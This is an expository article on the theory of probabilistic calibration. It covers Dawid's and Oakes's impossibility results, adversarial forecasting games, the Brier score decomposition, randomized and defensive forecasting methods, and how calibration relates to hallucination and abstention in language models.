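# Theoretical limits on an AI system being calibrated about its own ignorance

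## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Probability forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same match holds for 10%, 80% and every other probability the forecaster uses. Here, a forecaster is any system that states a probability before anyone knows the outcome, including a doctor, a betting market or a computer program that attaches a confidence to each of its answers. When a calibrated program reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time, so its users can expect about 30% of those answers to be wrong.

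In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid tests calibration with a graph of the observed frequency of rain against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Experienced weather forecasters come close to it, according to the studies Dawid cites. Political and economic pundits do not come close in the figures that *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes from Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

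The test compares the forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened. It doesn't use a "true" probability of rain on a given day, and Dawid doubted that such a probability had much practical meaning. We can therefore ask whether a forecaster would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen to make the forecasts look bad.

### The forecasting game

Theorists model that question as a game between a forecaster and an adversary. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives a recent statement of it. The game has a horizon of T rounds. In round t, the forecaster chooses a probability p_t between 0 and 1, and the adversary chooses the outcome y_t, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. They choose simultaneously, then reveal their choices. Each player may use the full history of earlier rounds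 and may randomize. The adversary cannot see p_t before fixing y_t, but this restriction matters only when the forecaster randomizes, since an adversary can work out a fixed rule's next forecast and defeat it.

The adversary represents the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against it also holds for any weather and any stream of questions, even when nobody is playing against the forecaster.

To score the game, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster stated p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. A perfect match would make m(p) equal to p·n(p). The calibration error adds up the gaps:

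calibration error = Σ |m(p) − p·n(p)|, summed over every probability p the forecaster used.

Ten invented days of rain forecasts show how it works.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorted by forecast, the same days give:

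| Forecast p | Days n(p) | Rainy days m(p) | Implied rainy days p·n(p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

The calibration error is 1.4, or 0.14 per forecast. Over the whole period, the forecasts implied five rainy days and four occurred, a gap of 1. The calibration error is larger because too few rainy days at one forecast probability do not cancel out too many at another. When theorists call a forecasting method calibrated, they usually mean that the error per forecast shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows.

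The formula depends on forecasts repeating. A forecaster who stated ten slightly different numbers near 0.5 would have ten groups of one day each and an error of about 5, even if rain fell on half the days. Foster and Vohra call the intuitive definition meaningless when no forecast recurs. They therefore restrict the forecaster to a finite list of values, which makes little difference in practice because many weather forecasters already round to one decimal place.

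### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

A forecaster can be calibrated with very little knowledge. Dawid pointed out that someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, and he treated calibration as a minimal desirable property for that reason.

Foster and Vohra give an example in which the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Over these four rounds, a forecaster who always states 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, and so does one who states 0, 1, 0, 1 and is right every time. A third forecaster states 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9. The event never happened when the forecast was 0.1, though those forecasts implied 0.2 occurrences, and it happened twice when the forecast was 0.9, though those implied 1.8. These two gaps of 0.2 add up to a calibration error of 0.4, which would grow to 10 after a hundred rounds of the same pattern. If the event is rain, the third forecaster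 is still much more useful than the one who always states 0.5 to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) stresses that calibration differs from accuracy, since perfectly calibrated forecasts can be perfectly accurate or highly inaccurate. The constant forecaster lacks refinement, the ability to separate occasions when the event happens from those when it does not.

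### The Brier score and its two parts

The standard way to measure both qualities together comes from Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging", or stating something other than what they believed. Brier's remedy was to score the squared distance between forecast and outcome. In today's usual form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average of (p_t − y_t)² over all rounds, and lower is better. (Brier also counted the squared error on "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

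The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which gives a forecaster no reason to misreport its belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating p = q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, as with the Brier score. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Under the absolute difference |p − y|, for example, a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain gets the best expected score by stating 0.

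The Brier score also splits into two parts. Take all the days with forecast p and let ā be the frequency of rain on them. Write each day's error p − y as (p − ā) + (ā − y), then square it and average over those days. The cross term vanishes because the differences ā − y add up to zero. What remains is (p − ā)², the squared gap between the forecast and the frequency, plus ā(1 − ā), the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaging over all groups, weighted by their size, gives

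Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score uses squared gaps and the calibration error uses absolute gaps, but if either one's average per forecast shrinks to zero, so does the other's. A low refinement score means good separation.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe the split in terms of bins and labels. A forecaster sorts days into bins and puts a number on each bin. The calibration score measures whether the numbers are right, and the refinement score measures how alike the days in each bin are. Changing the labels leaves the sorting untouched, provided distinct bins keep distinct labels. For the alternating outcomes the figures are:

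| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The slightly mislabelled forecasts score 25 times better than the calibrated but uninformative ones. But forecasts that sort the days can still score worse than a constant forecast if their labels are wrong enough. The ten-day forecaster above has a Brier score of 0.262, made up of 0.037 for calibration and 0.225 for refinement. Rain fell on four of the ten days, so a constant forecast of 0.4 would have scored better, at 0.24. Most of the calibration error comes from the 0.8 label, because it rained on only half of the days given that label. Correcting both faulty labels in hindsight would bring the ten-day forecaster's score down to 0.225, which is better than the constant forecast's.

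In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) prove that the split between calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error. They also prove that forecasts whose calibration score vanishes under the Brier rule are calibrated under every bounded proper rule. But one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can have better refinement under squared error and worse refinement under another proper rule, so which one is more informative can depend on what the forecasts are for.

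Calibration is useful to people who act on forecasts, even though it is a weak test. A person who picks the best action for each stated probability may later regret it if another action would have done better over all the days with that forecast. Foster and Hart show that this regret is exactly the calibration score when the person's own gains and losses define the scoring rule. Someone who follows calibrated forecasts therefore has no reason to second-guess the stated probabilities, but may still miss opportunities that a better-informed forecaster would have revealed.

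### Three things called calibration

Even an expert forecaster cannot always achieve a good refinement score. If each day had an independent 50% chance of rain, every forecaster's refinement score would stay close to 0.25. A forecaster who gives the same forecast every day also scores 0.25 when rain falls on alternate days, though anyone who spotted the pattern could score zero. The refinement score alone therefore does not show whether the uncertainty comes from the weather or from the forecaster's ignorance.

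Everything so far concerns **confidence calibration**, which means that among the claims given probability p, a fraction p turn out true. A system might also report how much of its uncertainty comes from its own lack of knowledge, and that report can be right or wrong too. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that looks at an X-ray and states a 50% chance that the bone will need a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from chance in the event itself, and more information of the same kind will not remove it. Or the scan may clearly belong to one of two types, one that always needs a cast and one that never does, which the program cannot tell apart. In that case the uncertainty is epistemic, and more information could remove it. If half of all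 such scans lead to a cast, the 50% forecast is calibrated either way.

The program has to output more than one number to express the difference. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) has it report a mean and a variance, where the variance measures how much the real probabilities vary among cases that look the same to the program. The mean is 1/2 in both examples, but the variance is 0 for the ambiguous scans and 1/4, the largest possible, for the two indistinguishable types. The report is calibrated when its mean and variance match the real ones.

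Calibration has another meaning for language models. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. **Generative calibration** means, roughly, that the texts to which the model gives high probability have about the same total probability under the model as under the distribution behind its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish this from confidence calibration, noting that a well-known graph of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions shows a different property from the one they study. As with the daily announcement of average rainfall, generative calibration doesn't require knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that a model that spreads its probability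 evenly over all plausible texts has no calibration error by their measure.

The two meanings of calibration can differ widely, as a question about a birthday shows. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives one of 365 dates at random, it can be calibrated as a generator of text even though the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If it attaches a confidence of 1/365 to the date, its confidence is calibrated as well. The harm comes when it states the date as fact. A plausible falsehood stated as fact is a hallucination. The model could instead abstain by explicitly declining to give a definite answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". If the training examples for the question mostly give dates, abstaining moves the model away from the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that does not hallucinate should therefore be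 poorly calibrated as a generator of text. Its confidence can still be as well calibrated as before.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not, because models can abstain when uncertain, while other researchers cite theorems to argue that language models will always hallucinate. Comparing such theorems, for any meaning of calibration, requires knowing what each one assumes. A bound on calibration error against the adversary holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. Other guarantees hold on average over cases drawn from some fixed source, and the strongest of these are distribution-free, meaning they hold for any such source. Still others depend on assumptions about the world that may be false. Kalai and Vempala's result, for example, concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch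 last Tuesday, whose truth no rule learned from the training data could settle.

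## Why no fixed forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence

A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior, a probability distribution over every possible sequence of outcomes. Each day's forecast is the prior's conditional probability of rain, given what has happened so far. The forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, which also means it never considers a set of bets fair if together they are sure to lose money. In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run.

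### Certainty about one's own calibration

A forecaster who gives rain probability p believes the gap between outcome and forecast will be 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so the expected gap is zero. Because this holds every day, whatever the earlier record, the variances of the daily gaps add up. Each variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so after T days the total gap has a typical size of at most √T/2, which is small compared with T. By Chebyshev's inequality, the forecaster's probability that the average gap is ε or more, in either direction, is at most 1/(4Tε²). Someone about to make 10,000 forecasts must therefore give at most a 1% chance that their average forecast will miss the frequency of rain by at least five percentage points.

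Dawid's theorem covers infinite sequences and many more tests. Each test looks at a set of days, and the choice to include a day can use only what the forecaster knew the day before. The set might contain the days that follow rain, or the days with a forecast close to 30%. If the set is infinite, the forecaster is certain that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

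All of these probabilities come from the forecaster's own prior. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but Kadane expected them to be proved wrong within days. Asking coherent forecasters whether they expect to be calibrated therefore doesn't distinguish good ones from bad ones, because they all give the same answer.

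The certainty is justified if the prior allows for the process that produces the weather. Suppose the forecaster assumes that rain falls independently each day with some fixed but unknown chance, and considers all values of that chance equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. If the assumption is true, the forecasts approach the real chance of rain and are calibrated.

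Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, whether it expects to be calibrated depends on further conditions. A language model lacks this feedback when it answers thousands of questions and never learns which answers were right.

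Dawid found the theorem troubling. Even if 80% of daily temperatures have come out above a coherent forecaster's median estimates for years, the forecaster still gives the next day's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding the new median, because that median already reflects the whole record. Raising the estimates is the obvious response, but it would mean abandoning the prior. A prior calibrated on every possible sequence would remove this conflict, but Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that one existed.

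### Oakes's proof and Dawid's adversary

In 1985 Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved on a single page that there is no such prior. Since the prior and the past record determine the next forecast x, an adversary can work it out and then make it rain with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½, and f(x) = 1 − x if x is above ½.

Suppose a forecast of x produces rain with probability f(x), where f(x) ≠ x for every x between 0 and 1, so no forecast is right. For example, a forecast of 30% produces an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% produces a 30% chance. On days when the forecast is a, rain falls independently with probability f(a), so if there are infinitely many such days, the frequency of rain on them approaches f(a) instead of a.

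Oakes's function has a small loophole. A forecaster could creep down towards ½ from above and never repeat a value. The chance of rain would then creep up towards ½ from below, and the gap would vanish. Dawid's published comment on the proof described a simpler adversary that closes the loophole, by making the outcome certain:

y_t = 1 if p_t < ½, and y_t = 0 otherwise.

The calibration error against this adversary is at least T/2, where T is the number of rounds. Let n(p) be the number of days on which the forecaster predicted p. If p is below ½, it rained on all of those days, so the gap between actual and implied rainy days is n(p)(1 − p), which is more than n(p)/2. If p is ½ or higher, it rained on none of them, and the gap is n(p)·p, which is at least n(p)/2. The n(p) add up to T, so the gaps add up to at least T/2.

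No fixed rule, however much meteorology it uses, can guarantee a calibration error below T/2. Forecasting ½ every day already guarantees an error of at most T/2, since the number of rainy days can never differ from T/2 by more than T/2. Merging the forecasts into broad groups doesn't help either. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* considers a test with two groups, forecasts below ½ and forecasts of ½ or more, and every fixed rule fails it against Dawid's adversary.

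Five rounds against Laplace's rule go as follows.

| Round | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The forecaster stated 1/2 three times and it rained none of those times, a gap of 1.5. It stated 1/3 and 2/5 once each and it rained both times, leaving gaps of 2/3 and 3/5. The gaps add up to a calibration error of about 2.77, just above the minimum of 2.5.

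### An orderly sequence

The alternating pattern in the table continues forever. After an even number of rounds, exactly half the days have been rainy, so Laplace's rule gives ½ and the adversary keeps the next day dry. After an odd number, slightly fewer than half have been rainy, so the forecast falls just below ½ and the adversary makes it rain. This pattern is easy to predict. Vovk (2006) makes the general point in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* that when a computer program produces the forecasts, the sequence that defeats it also looks computable, so some other program could predict it perfectly. The failure therefore doesn't come from the outcomes being inherently unpredictable. The second program has a defeating sequence of its own, which a third could predict, and so on.

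According to Belot, Mark Schervish proved that there are uncountably many sequences on which no computable forecasting rule is calibrated. None of these sequences is computable, because a program that printed one could also be used to forecast it without error.

The alternating sequence also shows that the impossibility depends on a test that distinguishes between very close forecasts. By round 100, Laplace's rule gives about 0.495 before a rainy day and exactly 0.5 before a dry one. Someone who grouped all forecasts between 45% and 55% would find rain on half of those days and no sign of miscalibration.

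One of the two ways around the result, which Vovk calls "cheats", is to blur the test so that nearby forecasts count as nearly the same. In Vovk's version, a skeptic bets against the forecasts. The stake must vary continuously with the forecast, and the forecaster knows in advance what the stake would be for each forecast. A positive stake pays off if the outcome is above the forecast, and a negative stake pays off if it is below. The forecaster chooses a probability at which the stake is zero. If there is none, the stake has the same sign for every forecast, and the forecaster chooses 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. The skeptic never makes money, and a fixed rule built on this idea passes blurred calibration tests on every sequence. But against Dawid's adversary, any rule that passes these tests must move its forecasts ever closer to ½, which makes them calibrated but almost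 uninformative.

A forecaster can also try to get around this limit by drawing its forecast at random and hiding the draw until the outcome is fixed. Belot notes that randomizing doesn't help if the adversary sees the number drawn before choosing the outcome. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, adds that if the possible forecasts always stay some fixed distance apart, an adversary who knows only the odds of the draw can still keep the forecaster from being calibrated.

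### When an AI system faces such an adversary

The proof requires that outcomes depend on the forecast and that an adversary can work out the forecast in advance. Rain doesn't depend on the forecast, and neither do exam questions written before the AI system existed, so the theorem gives no reason to expect poor calibration in such cases. But it does mean that any guarantee of good calibration must rest on an assumption about where the questions come from.

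The second condition is easy to meet with software. If a program always gives the same confidence for the same input, anyone with a copy can find out its confidence in advance. A hostile questioner could then pick true claims to which the program gives less than 50% and false claims to which it gives more. This questioner is weaker than Dawid's adversary, because they can only choose among claims that are already true or false. If the program put every true claim above 50% and every false one below, there would be no such claims to pick. Knowledge gives no such protection against an adversary who controls the outcome. A forecaster can face something closer to that control when the forecast influences the event, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it.

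Dawid thought that the conflict between coherence and calibration was harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users apply it tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions don't match what happens. This is sensible, but if the procedure for correcting the program is itself fixed, the program and the procedure together form another fixed rule, which is also miscalibrated on some sequence.

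### Is the certainty a defect?

Dawid considered this a serious problem for a person. Under Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen. Miscalibration could happen, but coherence forces the forecaster to give it probability zero. Kadane defended the forecaster in a comment, where certainty about the infinitely distant future seemed reasonable. No finite record can contradict a claim about a limit, which is what Dawid's theorem makes as stated. But Chebyshev's inequality also applies to finite records, and its 1% bound for 10,000 forecasts is already a strong commitment.

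Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turned the worry into an argument against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. Belot argues that Bayesians must be certain of succeeding at some tasks even when they know that failure is the typical result. Failure is "typical" in this sense if the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a "meagre" set, which can be defined using a game. Two players build an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s by taking turns to add a finite block of any length. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always ensure that the result falls outside it. For any forecasting rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set. Whatever the first player writes, the second can respond on every turn by imitating Dawid's adversary for long enough to push the average gap on the high or the low forecasts past 0.25.

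A meagre set can still be very likely. The sequences with half heads in the long run form a meagre set, but a fair coin produces one of them with probability one. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, use this example against the idea that a rational person must never be certain of a meagre set. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues had read that idea into Belot's argument. Nielsen and Stewart think Belot needs only the weaker claim that a rational person *may* sometimes doubt their own eventual success. Standard Bayesianism forbids even that doubt. This version of the complaint seems stronger because it doesn't require "typical" to mean "likely".

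One reply gives up countable additivity, the axiom that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their individual probabilities. The philosopher Adam Elga showed that without this axiom a coherent person can doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth, and Nielsen and Stewart defend this reply. *Deceptive Credences* (2020), which examines the exchange, describes an extreme failure of convergence in which a person's probabilities can approach certainty in a false hypothesis without any sign that it is false.

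Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, examined how much modesty this reply allows. They consider an observer of a sequence of 0s and 1s who may doubt whether any law governs it, or which law does. A coherent prior is free of both doubts exactly when it is countably additive over the relevant events, but some priors that are not countably additive are still free of one. Every coherent prior also has what they call a "seed of orgulity", meaning that after enough data that fit a pattern, the observer must become almost certain that the pattern will hold for any fixed number of further outcomes, such as the next thousand. Nielsen and Stewart answer that the reply needs only some priors to allow doubt, and some do.

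Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of Belot's worry goes away for a large but finite number of observations. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, identifies several classes of problems in which convergence to the truth is typical in Belot's sense, but proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not typical.

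Most of these replies concern convergence to the truth about a hypothesis, and they help less with calibration. Dawid believed that dropping countable additivity would leave the conclusion about calibration essentially unchanged. The finite bound supports this, because its derivation never adds up infinitely many probabilities. The same bound holds if we reverse the sign of the gap on each day when the forecast is ½ or more, because the forecaster knows the forecast before the outcome. A coherent forecaster who rejects countable additivity must therefore still bet at 99 to 1 that the average of these adjusted gaps over 10,000 forecasts will be less than five percentage points from zero. The forecaster always loses this bet against Dawid's adversary, because every adjusted gap is then at least 50 points.

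## How randomized forecasts restore calibration, and how fast

Dawid's adversary must know whether the next forecast is below ½ before it chooses the weather. A forecaster can hide this by tossing a coin in private and stating, say, 40% or 60% depending on the result. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that private draws can restore calibration. For any tolerance ε above zero, some randomized rule brings the expected calibration error per forecast down to ε or less in the long run, whatever the outcomes. This holds even if the adversary knows the rule, the odds of each draw and all past forecasts and outcomes, as long as it cannot see the current draw.

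Foster and Vohra had written up the result by 1991, but the paper took seven years to appear. According to Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many editors rejected it without review because they thought the result "cannot be true".

### The minimax proof

Hart's 1995 proof turns the problem into a finite game. The forecaster may use only m evenly spaced values, from 1/(2m) to 1 − 1/(2m). With m = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Every probability is then within 1/(2m) of a permitted value. Since the horizon T is also fixed, each player has a finite number of possible plans.

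Suppose for now that the adversary must announce its strategy before the game starts. The strategy may use randomness and react to the record, but together with the record so far it determines the chance of rain the next day. The forecaster calculates this chance and states the nearest permitted value. If the chance is 72%, for example, the forecaster says 75%.

These forecasts are slightly off because of rounding, by at most 1/(2m) per day and T/(2m) in total. Luck adds some error as well, because rain won't fall on exactly the expected number of days. The difference between each day's outcome and its true chance of rain averages zero and has a variance of at most 1/4. Over n days with the same forecast, these differences add up to a total with a typical size of at most ½√n. The sum of these totals over all m forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses each one T/m times, which gives m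 × ½√(T/m) = ½√(mT). Together,

expected calibration error ≤ T/(2m) + ½√(mT).

A longer list of values reduces the rounding error but increases the noise, because each forecast has fewer days over which luck can even out. The best compromise makes the two terms equal. Setting T/m = √(mT) gives m³ = T, so m should be about T^(1/3), and the error is then about T^(2/3). For a million forecasts, leaving out the factors of ½, the terms are:

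| Permitted values m | Rounding T/m | Noise √(mT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 |

With m = 100, each term is 10,000. Including the factors of ½, the bound on total error is 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000, or an average of one percentage point per forecast. The average shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts.

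So far the forecaster has known the adversary's strategy, and for each such strategy there is a reply that keeps the expected error within the bound. The theorem needs a single strategy that does so against every adversary. Inferring the second claim from the first is usually a mistake. In Hart's example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the inference is valid in a finite game if the players may randomize.

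Matching pennies shows why forecasters must be allowed to randomize. Two players each show a coin, and one of them wins if the coins match. That player can win against either side by matching it, but no fixed choice wins against both. A player who tosses the coin wins half the time against any opponent. A fixed forecasting rule is like a penny shown in advance, because an adversary can predict the forecast and respond to it. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra quote Mark Schervish's explanation that randomizing helps because an adversary trying to make many different forecasts look bad at once leaves each forecaster more room to look good.

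The minimax theorem shows that a suitable randomized strategy exists but does not identify it. Searching for it directly is infeasible because a plan must specify a forecast for every possible history of outcomes. With 11 permitted forecasts and only ten days, there are 1,023 histories and 11^1023 plans, a number with more than a thousand digits.

### Forecast hedging

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) give a method simple enough to carry out by hand. It uses only the forecaster's own record, so it requires no knowledge of the weather. The permitted forecasts are 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each of them, the forecaster tracks an error, which is the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast minus the forecast. A positive error means it rained more often than forecast.

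If any permitted forecast has an error of zero, the forecaster states it. Unused forecasts count as having no error, so the forecaster tries each one early on. Otherwise, because the frequency of rain is between 0 and 1, the error is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Somewhere in between, a forecast with a positive error comes just before one with a negative error. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with odds that make the expected error zero.

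Suppose that N = 10 and the two neighbours have these records:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Error | Chance of drawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | +0.1 | 2/3 |
| 40% | 20 | 4 | 20% | −0.2 | 1/3 |

The odds balance because 2/3 × 0.1 equals 1/3 × 0.2. In days, the 30% forecast has had two rainy days too many and the 40% forecast four too few. The sum of the squares of these gaps is 2² + 4² = 20. After one more day it becomes:

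| Forecast drawn | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.29 | 18.89 |
| 40% | 15.56 | 23.36 |
| Average over the draw | 20.71 | 20.38 |

An adversary who could see the forecast would make it rain after a forecast of 30% and keep it dry after 40%, adding more than 3 to the sum either way. An adversary who can't see the draw can add only 0.71 on average. When the forecast is visible, the adversary can add more if that forecast already has a larger gap. The random draw cancels most of this effect, and the remainder depends on how far apart the permitted forecasts are.

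In the long run, the expected error per forecast is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 for this list. No method can guarantee less with the same list. If every day has an independent 5% chance of rain, even the nearest permitted forecasts, 0 and 10%, are off by five percentage points. Foster and Hart's proof also includes a noise term of about √(NT) in the bound on total error, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the best choice of N again gives a total error of roughly T^(2/3).

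Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because today's error tends to offset past ones and the method doesn't try to predict rain. They suggest this may help explain why well-calibrated forecasts of elections and sports are so common, though they don't claim that the forecasters hedge deliberately.

### Fixed forecasts and blurred tests

In the example, the random draw only moves the forecast between 30% and 40%. If the test treated neighbouring forecasts as nearly the same, the forecaster might not need to randomize. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster use a deterministic rule that is "weakly calibrated" in this sense.

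Foster and Hart's version of such a test spreads each forecast over overlapping bins. If the bins are centred on 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, a forecast of 43% might count as 0.7 of a day in the 40% bin and 0.3 of a day in the 50% bin. A tiny change in the forecast then changes the score only slightly.

For each possible forecast c, let φ(c) be the weighted average of the past gaps in the bins that c would fall into. Because the bins overlap, φ varies continuously with c. The forecaster looks for a value where φ is zero, just as it looks for a zero stake against Vovk's skeptic. If φ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a value exists. Otherwise the forecaster can safely state 0 or 1.

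Whatever happens next, the new error cannot on balance push the gaps further in the direction they already lean. The sum of the squared gaps therefore grows by at most 1 per round and is at most T after T rounds. No bin can be off by more than √T days, which is 1,000 days out of a million. With 11 bins, the gaps add up to at most √(11 × 1,000,000), or about 3,300. This bound holds on every sequence and doesn't depend on chance.

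The method of guarding against a skeptic's bets is called defensive forecasting, and *Defensive forecasting* proves that it works even if the skeptic chooses a new betting rule every round. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the randomized methods from this result. If a small change in the forecast can make the skeptic's stakes jump, the forecaster smooths the stakes, finds a fixed forecast that is safe against the smoothed stakes, and then draws at random from values close to it. For yes-or-no events, the forecaster needs at most two values, which can be arbitrarily close together, so the method uses only a tiny amount of randomness.

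Calibrated forecasts are harder to compute for events with more than two outcomes. Foster and Hart replace the intermediate value theorem with Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable forecast exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that an efficient algorithm with a low enough weak calibration error would also give an efficient way to compute approximate Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player can gain much by changing only their own. This would make a class of apparently hard problems efficiently solvable, which they consider unlikely.

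In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (November 2026), Ji and Gu prove that for yes-or-no events under a blurred test, no method, fixed or randomized, can improve on a worst-case error of order √T over T forecasts. They measure the error by the largest possible value of Σ f(p_t)(y_t − p_t), where f is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its argument. A fixed rule they cite, due to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, achieves this order. Its forecasts are always within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of some perfectly calibrated sequence, which is 2,001 for a million forecasts.

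Coin flips are not enough to prove this, because a forecaster can offset earlier gaps by shading its forecasts slightly, adding almost no error. Ji and Gu's adversary makes rain more likely when it has rained more than the forecasts implied, and less likely when it has rained less. To correct an excess of rain, the forecaster must then overstate a chance that is already above ½, and a smooth test detects this. If the total gap still reaches √T/3, the adversary makes every remaining day rainy or every remaining day dry, so the gap cannot shrink.

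A forecaster using a fixed rule that passes blurred tests can also publish each forecast before the outcome is settled without losing the guarantee, a property that *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls leakiness. This is useful in repeated games, where players can all see the same forecast of everyone's behaviour and respond to it. If they respond almost optimally, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time.

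### Interval forecasts

A forecaster can also avoid randomization by stating a narrow range. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) studies a game in which the forecaster announces two values at most 2ε apart. The day counts towards the higher value if it rains and towards the lower one if it stays dry.

The records in the hedging example show why this works. Suppose the forecaster announces "30% to 40%" instead of drawing one of the two. If it rains, the day counts as a 40% forecast and reduces the shortage of rain at 40% from 4 days to 3.4. If it stays dry, the day counts as a 30% forecast and reduces the excess at 30% from 2 days to 1.7. The record improves either way, so the forecaster no longer needs to hide anything. When the frequency of rain recorded for some value is already within ε of that value, the forecaster announces that value alone.

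Gupta and Ramdas prove that with m permitted values and ε = 1/(2m), the average error exceeds ε by at most m/T. With m = 100 and a million forecasts, the total error is at most 5,000 + 100. Hart's bound for the same list of values was 5,000 + 5,000, so the intervals remove almost all of the noise. Gupta and Ramdas also show that with ordinary randomized forecasts and a fixed ε, the error in excess of ε cannot shrink faster than 1/√T in the worst case.

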